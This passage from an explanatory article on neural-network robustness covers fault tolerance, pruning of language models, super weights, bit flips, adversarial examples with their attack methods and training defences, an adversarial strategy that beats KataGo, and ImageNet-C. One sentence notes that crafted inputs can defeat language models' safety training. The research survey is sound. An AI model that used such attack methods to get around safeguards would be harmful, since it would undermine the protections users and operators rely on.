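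The effect depends on how much damage there is, how it is distributed, and the starting weights from which the network was trained. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75 per cent of the food words correctly but at most 34 per cent of the words in any other category. A second version, trained from different random starting weights, did not show this pattern after the same damage. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found that damage to both sides of their distributed network was far more harmful than the same amount of damage to one side.

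Early studies suggested that cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to the weights all had similar effects. Guest and colleagues found that whether the type of damage matters depends on what the network has learned. In one model of how people store meanings, cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts alike, while adding noise to the weights affected animals more. After they trained the model on a different set of items, cutting connections affected artefacts more. In a second model, which carried out routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage had equivalent effects except shrinking all the weights by the same factor.

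### Engineers test the claim

Engineers who wanted to build networks into machines needed to know whether a faulty component would matter. In the late 1980s, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci complained in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* that the evidence for fault tolerance was mostly anecdotal. They tested CMAC, a type of network used to control robot arms. Each input to a CMAC network selects a fixed number of weights, and the output is their sum. They trained networks with 250 weights to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, using 4, 8 or 16 weights for each input.

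The researchers simulated two faults: a lost weight, which becomes zero, and a saturated weight, whose most significant bit is stuck at 1. They put the faults where they expected the most harm. Distributing the representation of each input over more weights reduced the error from lost weights, because each weight contributed less to the output. But it increased the error from saturated weights, because a faulty weight then affected the output for more inputs.

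A single fault could increase the average error tenfold. The average error was still small, because the intact networks were very accurate, but most of the increase came from a narrow range of inputs. A robot arm controlled by such a network might move correctly in almost every position but badly in one.

Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found the same difference between faults in hidden units. A unit stuck at one of the supply voltages can cause a much larger error than one whose output falls to zero, because it adds a false signal as well as removing a true one. To reduce these errors, they used many more hidden units and limited how much each could contribute.

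Segee and Carter wrote in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* (1994) that networks "are not inherently tolerant of the loss of processing elements". They compared two types of network and found that fault tolerance depended on the type, the training method and even the initial state. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* showed that networks that behave identically when intact can differ significantly in how well they survive hardware failures, so an ordinary accuracy test cannot show which of two networks would survive better.

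Sequin and Clay proposed in 1990 training networks with faults, by switching off random hidden units while the network learns. In one test of the idea, four small networks, each with 8 inputs, 30 hidden units and 8 outputs, learned while their hidden units failed with a probability of 0, 5, 10 or 30 per cent. The networks trained with more failures performed better when hidden units failed after training. Segee and Carter found that the method helped one type of network dramatically but only marginally improved multilayer perceptrons, the layered type that includes NETtalk.

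Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether retraining a layered network could compensate for a fault. Even a single error noticeably affected the network's output, and retraining reduced the effect but did not remove it. Designers of conventional systems try to confine an error to the part where it occurs. Piuri pointed out that distributed representation rules this out, because an error in one neuron affects the whole network's computation.

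These results are consistent with the NETtalk experiment, because NETtalk degraded gracefully, while Piuri was testing for complete fault tolerance. Phatak and Koren calculated in the 1990s that a network needs at least threefold redundancy to guarantee a correct output after any single fault. Running three copies of any program and taking a majority vote would give the same guarantee. Phatak and Koren also found that ordinary networks have good partial tolerance without any redundancy.

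### Dropout and the location of damage

Dropout later made training with missing units common, although its purpose was to stop networks from fitting accidental details of their training data. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units in a layer, often half of them, so the rest have to produce the answer.

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks to Internal Architecture and Weight Perturbations*, damaged AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, one layer at a time. The intact network's five top-ranked labels included the right one for 79.1 per cent of the test images. Removing a random half of the connections into the first layer reduced this figure to 26.9 per cent. The same damage to the second layer reduced it to 60.7 per cent, and damage to any one of the next three layers left it at 70.8 per cent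 or more.

The two layers trained with dropout did better still. Removing up to 80 per cent of the connections into either one reduced performance by less than 5 per cent. These layers were also by far the largest, so dropout may not be the only reason.

Removing whole units did more harm than removing the same share of connections at random. In the second to fifth layers, performance fell almost in proportion to the share of units removed, which is close to the ideal of graceful degradation. But removing 30 per cent of the first layer's units reduced performance by more than 70 per cent, and removing half reduced it by more than 95 per cent. All the later layers depend on the first, so they cannot recover information that it fails to extract. Under the theoretical bounds on neuron failure, faults in early layers can also do more harm than faults in later ones.

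Cheney and colleagues also added random noise to all the weights into a layer. In any layer after the second, noise as large as the ordinary variation among the layer's weights reduced the network's performance by less than 6 per cent. This tolerance of noise is similar to NETtalk's, although the network has thousands of times as many weights.

Experiments like these usually simulate the loss of a unit on a computer that is working normally. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) instead put each neuron on its own cheap microcontroller. They reported that accuracy held up when up to 15 per cent of the neurons failed. Their network has only 20 hidden neurons, so 15 per cent is about three. The network also depends on a separate coordinator to pass in the data and collect the results. Unless the designer duplicates the coordinator,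 its failure stops the whole system.

### Removing parts of language models

Engineers often prune a trained network, removing parts of it to make it smaller and faster. They choose the parts whose loss will do the least harm. Successful pruning is therefore evidence of spare capacity, but it does not show that a network can lose the same number of parts at random and still work well.

Large language models can lose whole layers because each layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. If a layer is removed, the next one still receives most of its usual input. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes a method that removes the block of consecutive layers whose output is most similar to its input. A short period of retraining can then repair some of the damage. Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, could lose roughly half its layers before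 its performance collapsed, the kind of abrupt drop past a threshold that Kulakov and colleagues warned about.

*PIP* (2025) shows how the loss grows in OPT, a family of smaller models. It measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Lower values are better.

| Perplexity in *PIP* | Intact | About 12% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
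|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

Each cut removes a similar share of the model, but the first does modest harm and the last does much more. The larger models also degrade more slowly. Removing about 30 per cent of the model multiplies perplexity by nearly six in the smallest, with 1.3 billion weights, but by less than three in the one with 6.7 billion.

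Retraining can make up for much of the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes tests that pruned language models and then trained them to represent the meaning of texts. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the layers usually did little harm, but performance fell sharply as the number of remaining weights approached 1 billion. The number of weights left predicted the result better than the share of layers removed did.

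A model can also pass a simple test after losing an ability that the test does not measure. Many current models solve hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and they usually do better when they can write more. According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), pruning can remove 20 to 30 per cent of a model's layers with little effect on perplexity or on answers to simple questions. But removing only two or three layers eliminated the benefit of longer reasoning, and in one model with 7 billion weights, removing even one layer did substantial harm. Letting the pruned models make several separate attempts at a problem still helped somewhat.

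Long reasoning may be fragile for the same reason as a rule that fails if any one of its many conditions is unmet. Damage that makes each step slightly less reliable will barely lower scores on a test of single steps, but it can spoil most solutions that need 100 correct steps. A model that corrects its own mistakes would lose less accuracy.

Engineers can also delete individual weights. The simplest method deletes the smallest. Wanda, introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), instead ranks weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of their inputs, because a small weight matters if it multiplies a large input. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that deleting the smallest weights consistently raised perplexity the most, while Wanda and another method that accounts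 for inputs kept it close to the original in most models. But Wanda raised Falcon 7B's perplexity from 19.93 to 85.68, so models of similar size can respond very differently to the same method.

Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. It is a mild form of the damage that NETtalk withstood, because rounding changes every weight by a small, limited amount. Engineers now routinely store language-model weights in about 4 bits, the precision that Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated for NETtalk. Unusually large values, called outliers, make quantization harder. Sixteen levels between −2 and 2 are about a quarter of a unit apart, but if the same levels must cover −100 to 100 to include an outlier, they are more than 12 units apart and rounding erases the differences among all the ordinary values.

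### A single weight

Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that setting one particular outlier weight to zero, out of several billion weights, can destroy a language model's ability to produce sensible text. They called it a super weight. It sits in an early layer and helps produce an exceptionally large activation that passes through the later layers. Those layers have learned to depend on this activation, so removing the weight disrupts all of them.

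A later study, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), confirmed the effect in the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of the OLMo language model. In some other models, deleting the largest weights had no effect. The study concluded that a weight's size does not show whether it is critical, and that this depends on the pattern of outlier activations in each family of models. The other models may still have critical weights, since a search by size could have missed them.

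Random testing would seldom reveal a super weight, a single weight whose loss would ruin the model. Even an experiment that deletes 1 per cent of the weights will miss it 99 times in 100, so the average result would suggest graceful degradation. Training had produced this dependence on one weight even though distributed representation was supposed to prevent it.

### A single bit

A hardware fault can delete a weight or make it enormous. The standard 32-bit format stores a number as a sign (1 bit), a fraction (23 bits) and the exponent of a power of two (8 bits). Flipping the last fraction bit of a weight of 0.01 changes the weight by about one part in ten million. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, making it about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

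A network's sums can average out many small errors, but not one error of that size. Whenever its input is active, the huge weight dominates every sum that includes it. Some networks pass each sum through a function with a fixed maximum, which limits the effect on later layers. Many modern networks use functions with no upper limit, so the error spreads. The same flip shrinks a weight of 2 or more almost to zero, which is usually much less harmful, but most trained weights are far smaller than 2.

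In 2019, Hong and colleagues measured how bit flips affect image classifiers. Most of the networks they tested had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by more than 90 per cent. They estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the weights in a large network had a bit that could reduce accuracy by more than 10 per cent if flipped. If only one of the 32 bits in each of these weights is dangerous, roughly one random flip in 70 would do that much harm. A random fault could therefore hit one of these bits quite easily, but would be unlikely to hit a super weight.

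Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage from a flipped bit, which can change such a number by at most 128, half its range of 256 values. However, the program usually multiplies a group of these numbers by a shared scale, often stored in a format with an exponent. Flipping a bit in that exponent would alter every weight in the group.

Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, but a faulty processor can produce a wrong result without any bit in memory flipping. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the machine reports no error. In its 2023 technical report on the Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two because the training used so many chips. Its engineers located the faulty machines partly by repeating computations that should have given identical results.

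An error during training can have different consequences from the same error in a finished network. Later training may correct a slightly wrong weight, much as retraining repaired NETtalk. But a huge value can enter the calculation that updates the other weights and corrupt them too. If the training program saves the corrupted weights, replacing the faulty chip will not restore the model, and the engineers will have to go back to an earlier copy.

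### Which damage is graceful

The experiments support the 1980s promise of graceful degradation when faults are limited in size and scattered over many parts that do similar work. Examples include random noise in the weights, rounding, and the loss of random connections in AlexNet's later layers. Networks also tolerate some larger losses when an engineer chooses which parts to remove, though often only up to a threshold.

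A neural network does not degrade gracefully when one fault can produce a very large value, or when much of the network depends on the part that fails. Engineers can deal with large values by limiting the range of each signal, as Clay and Sequin did, and by using error-correcting memory. Critical parts are harder to protect because training creates them without identifying them, and a network with a critical part can perform normally until that part fails.

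## Experiments with inputs chosen to cause errors

Random changes to an image seldom cause a classifier to make an error, but a deliberate search almost always finds a change that does. In this respect, the weakness resembles a language model's super weight.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image *x* that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that made the network answer *l*. That is, they minimised ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel kept within its normal range. This problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so they used an optimisation program to find approximate solutions.

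The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image.

The same researchers compared changes chosen to cause errors with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left the digits barely readable to people, but accuracy was still 51 per cent. The gap is roughly what the square-root rule predicts for images of 784 pixels.

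Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks that the search had not used. Examples made for one network caused errors 20 per cent of the time in a smaller one, which made no errors under stronger random noise. Some examples also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different digits. The weakness therefore can't be due only to one network's starting weights or training set.

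Goodfellow and colleagues based a much faster attack on their argument that many small changes add up. They computed the gradient of the network's error, which measures how quickly the error would rise if each pixel became brighter. They then brightened every pixel with a positive gradient by a fixed amount ε and darkened every pixel with a negative gradient by the same amount. On a simple linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The changes were visible, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily.

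A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, so its confidence gave no sign of the errors.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the assumption behind this attack, that a network behaves like a single linear function near an image. Many networks are linear only within small regions of the space of possible inputs, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many such regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes the literal version of the linear explanation. But a network's error can rise fairly steadily along a path even if the slope keeps changing, so small aligned changes may still add up much as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

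### Training against the attack

Researchers now usually fix the size of the change and search for the most harmful one. Let *f_θ* be a network with weights *θ*, and let *y* be the correct label of image *x*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The attacker's problem is to find

max *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δ_*i*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

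For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit ε is 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255.

Projected gradient descent is a common way to search for inputs that cause errors. The attacking program starts from a random change within the limit, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes a value past the limit, the program moves it back to the limit. In a typical CIFAR-10 setting, the program takes ten steps of 2/255. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used this method on an ordinarily trained network and made it give a wrong label of the attacker's choice 99.6 per cent of the time.

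Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. At each step, the training program takes a batch of labelled images and attacks each of them using the network's current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. The new weights have different weaknesses, so the program has to repeat the attack on the next batch. In the notation above, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of the attacker's maximum:

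min over *θ* of E[max over δ of *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + δ), *y*)].

In an early trial by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the error on digit images altered to cause mistakes from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86 to 90 per cent. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom give a network a hard case to learn from. These figures come from a one-step attack, and a longer search can find changes that one step misses, so any measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true accuracy. Most researchers now test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

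The improvement requires more computation during training and comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On ordinary images, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, with the limits given above.

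The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey still fails on about a quarter of the attacked images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Swin-L, one of the strongest robust networks, on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Adversarially trained networks | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
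|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 networks (Bunzel) | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust network (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks (Bunzel) | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (Reznik and colleagues) | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images to see how far larger networks and more data could raise accuracy under attack. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to choose the settings for a new network, which reached 73.7 per cent accuracy under attack, about three percentage points above the previous record. The formula predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, however large the network and training set are.

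Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of that year. All their experiments together used a little over 10²² operations, so the estimate extends the trend by almost eight orders of magnitude. It is better evidence that these methods are inefficient than that the problem can't be solved. Deliberately built inputs can also defeat the safety training of language models, and the paper cites researchers who consider securing such models difficult or even futile.

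### Whether the same images fool people

Some of the predicted shortfall may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and three members of the team tried to classify them. Their accuracy was about 64 per cent. Assuming people would recognise all the images that the network got right, human accuracy on the whole test would be about 90 per cent, close to the predicted plateau.

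The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. On the valid images, the network scored 79.5 per cent and people an estimated 96.5 per cent, so the invalid images did not account for most of the gap between them.

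This comparison still favours people, because the attack was aimed at the network. A fair comparison would also need images optimised against a person, but nobody can compute a gradient for a person's visual system. Researchers instead attack networks and show people the resulting images. As Bartoldson and colleagues recount, Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that images made to fool ordinary networks could also fool people, but only people who had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that images made to fool adversarially trained networks misled people more easily. More time to look did not always help people in the 2023 study or the CIFAR-10 test.

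People can often predict which mistake a network will make, even when they would not make it themselves. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images with a choice of labels and guessed which label a computer would assign. They guessed correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images. A person can see that a pattern looks a bit like an armadillo without believing that it is one, but the network had no way to express that difference.

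Even after adversarial training, networks can classify images very differently from people. Reznik and colleagues showed this with 1,008 images designed to make pairs of adversarially trained networks disagree. For each image, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and used an image generator to search for a picture that one network would confidently put in the first class and the other in the second. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the images made for pairs that included it, each network agreed with individual people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched a person's own 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

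On every image, exactly one of the two networks must agree with a given person, so their average agreement has to be 50 per cent. The first figure is therefore less damning than it looks. The experiment could have shown that people consistently sided with one network, but it did not. A better comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the researchers had selected difficult images.

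### Useful features that people cannot see

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects whether "brittle" is the right word for the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on patterns that really predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*, with an average of zero across images. It is useful if the average E[*y* *f*(*x*)] is positive, which means its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards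 a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. An image of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

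When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of real photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a second version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs were labelled as cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7 per cent, so the alterations must have contained information that also helps to classify real photographs.

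In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a set of images that kept mainly robust features. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way became fairly resistant to attack. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

The account by Ilyas and colleagues also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to find the same fragile features. It partly explains why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, because the training discourages a network from using patterns that would have improved it. This loss of accuracy is not inevitable in every task. They describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

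A change that is tiny to the eye may be large in the feature that the network measures. A machine that sorts banknotes by their magnetic ink would likewise change its answer if someone altered the ink but not the picture. Its users wouldn't call it brittle, because they want it to read the ink. The users of an image classifier want it to recognise what people see, and by that standard it loses its accuracy after a very small change. Shortcuts are similar, except that a person can usually see the misleading cue once someone points it out.

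### Objections and bugs

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples involve no useful features by searching for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the correct answer. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but produced the intended error in a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard attacks.

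When Nakkiran trained a network on these images with shifted labels, it gave dogs the label that dogs had carried in training, as a person would expect, and scored only 2.5 per cent on the correct labels. Even with the standard attack, Nakkiran's replication gave a weaker result than the original, scoring 23.7 per cent on the correct labels and 40.4 per cent on the shifted ones. The balance between hidden and visible features therefore depends on the details of the attack.

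Nakkiran also built a task whose data contained no fragile features. A network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, but a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule can solve this task and tolerate changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. After the network had trained long enough to memorise almost all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the network had already learned a good rule before further training made it brittle.

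In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the alterations mattered. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7 per cent on the normal test. The wrong labels contained information about how the first network classified images, so the second network could partly reconstruct the first. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

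In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that distillation can produce a useful classifier only if the features it transfers are useful. Nakkiran's experiment supports this, since those images also had labels chosen to match a network's errors, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues also accepted that bugs exist, but claimed that fixing all of them would still leave the fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two, reserving the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

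*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about adversarial examples, compares a network vulnerable to them to a hastily written program that passes its tests but fails on inputs they do not cover. As the essay notes, however, separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug, whereas adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The comparison therefore fits standard adversarial examples badly, though it fits Nakkiran's well because they do not transfer.

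Buckner suggested in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some of the fragile features may be artefacts rather than noise or real patterns in the world. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. For example, the Doppler effect makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to drop as the train passes. A listener who does not know about the effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed, but a weather radar uses the same effect to measure how fast rain is moving.

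Artefacts can therefore lead to correct predictions and still be misleading. On this view, the fact that a feature transfers between networks is weak evidence that it belongs to the photographed object, because similar networks produce similar artefacts. Engineers need to know where a fragile feature comes from to decide whether to remove or keep it, and for most such features nobody yet knows. Buckner's proposal does not identify which features are artefacts, so it is more a research programme than a rival explanation.

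### Interference between features

Another account starts from the fact that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in. Researchers call this superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and if there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others. If *a_i* is the strength of feature *i* and *v_i* is its direction, with length 1, the reading for feature *j* is

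*a_j* + Σ *a_i*(*v_i* · *v_j*), summed over all the other features.

Suppose feature *j* overlaps by +0.05 or −0.05 with each of 1,000 others. A normal image might contain ten of these at full strength, which shifts the reading of *j* by at most 0.5, and usually by much less because positive and negative overlaps cancel. An attacker who adds 400 features with positive overlaps, each at strength 0.1, shifts it by 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2, twice the shift that *j* itself causes when present. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that interference stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can create combinations that never occur naturally.

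Here, a distributed representation has to encode many patterns in relatively few dimensions. The four-input associator could store only four uncorrelated patterns. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, and that the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Its researchers were hesitant to say how much this explains in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes three further experiments, on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would explain why adversarial changes look like meaningless noise, since the attacker alters many features that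 are unrelated to the target but overlap with it. It could also explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks, but only if those networks pack their features in similar ways.

Superposition is compatible with the other explanations, because the overlapping features may themselves be useful. If it is a major cause, networks are vulnerable partly because they store many things in the same units, which researchers in the 1980s expected to make them degrade gracefully. The other explanations connect the vulnerability less directly to that expectation.

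### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas people can disagree about whether a change to a photograph of a dog ought to matter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with a hand-coded search through possible moves and plays far better than any person. They trained an opposing program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

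The opposing program does not play Go well. Its most effective strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

Every move in these games is legal and visible, so the failures do not depend on invisible changes. The fragile-features account does not justify them either, because a pattern that makes KataGo misjudge a lost group does not help it win. The positions are unfamiliar because competent players would hardly ever produce them, but a competent person who understands the rules can see what is happening. KataGo also uses search to look ahead, but this did not make up for the error.

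Defences have only partly helped. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted after KataGo's developers trained it against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes tests of three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the weakness, training repeatedly against new opponents, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but all three lost to new versions of the ring strategy.

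The same study used Go as a favourable case because the programs are on average far stronger than people, and the game has no built-in conflict between playing well normally and playing well against an unusual opponent. High average skill and a clear goal were not enough to remove one known weakness, even though its discoverers could describe it in a sentence.

### Whether the worst case is a fair test

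Networks were originally promised to degrade gracefully when damaged or given degraded input, and the first experiments support that promise. A network that still reads half the digits when people can hardly read them is degrading gracefully under noise. McClelland and colleagues made an exception for input errors that point to the wrong memory, and adversarial examples consist of such errors. Judging the promise by an opponent's best effort holds networks to a standard that advocates never claimed they would meet. Attackers also regularly find inputs that break hand-coded software that has handled ordinary data for years.

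These results challenge Waltz's version of the promise more directly. He expected networks to cope with new cases by settling on the nearest match. An adversarial image is extremely close to the original by any measure that a person would use, yet the network matches it to something else. The KataGo games show the same problem with positions that a person can reason through easily. A network's measure of closeness evidently differs from a person's.

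These errors matter more in use when someone gains from causing them. A spam filter or a fraud detector has opponents who keep trying, and once one of them finds a weakness, others can copy it, as people did with the Go strategy, so the worst case can soon become common. A camera that counts ripe apples will probably never have an opponent, so its accuracy in bad light or in an unfamiliar orchard is a better guide to how well it will work than its errors on inputs chosen to fool it.

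## Experiments with ordinary noise and unfamiliar conditions

A camera in an orchard has to work in rain, fog and failing light, even if nobody is trying to fool it. To measure the effect of such conditions, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a test called ImageNet-C, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They corrupted the ImageNet test photographs in 15 ways, including random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation and heavy compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

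The corruption error for each type of corruption is a network's error rate summed over five levels of severity and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, so AlexNet scores 100 per cent. A network can do well on this measure just by being better at classifying images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images and so compares only the accuracy lost to corruption. They wanted to identify networks that were "degrading more gracefully" even if their total error was higher.

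| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made little more than half as many mistakes as AlexNet on clean photographs, but its error rate rose slightly more when the images were corrupted. Judging by the two scores together, AlexNet's average error rose from 43.5 to nearly 80 per cent, and ResNet-50's from 23.9 to about 60 per cent. These are large increases, although many people would also struggle with the most severely corrupted images.

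The larger networks in the table lost less accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich credited "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity", which is close to what the advocates of the 1980s would have predicted. Their explanation is plausible, but the networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that redundancy was the cause.

The scores add up a network's errors at the five severities, so they don't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. A network with errors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent gets the same total as one with errors of 25, 25, 25, 85 and 90, although only the first degrades gracefully. Even a plot of all five values could mislead, because the designers chose how far apart to set the severities, and a wide enough gap between two of them can make a gradual decline look sudden.

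*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey, quotes researchers who think ImageNet-C underestimates how well networks would perform in many applications. The test treats every image as the network's first encounter with a corruption. A real camera with a dirty lens produces the same smear in every picture, so a system that adjusted to recent images could recover some of its accuracy. Ordinary classifiers don't adjust unless an engineer adds a procedure for it.

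Training on corrupted images is a more obvious remedy, but Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier studies in which it generalised poorly. Networks trained on one type of blur still had trouble with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions in the test, since a network could learn to handle those without getting any better at handling others.

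### From one frame to the next

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time, tilting, brightening or growing. They counted how often a network's answer changed between neighbouring frames, whether or not the answer was right.

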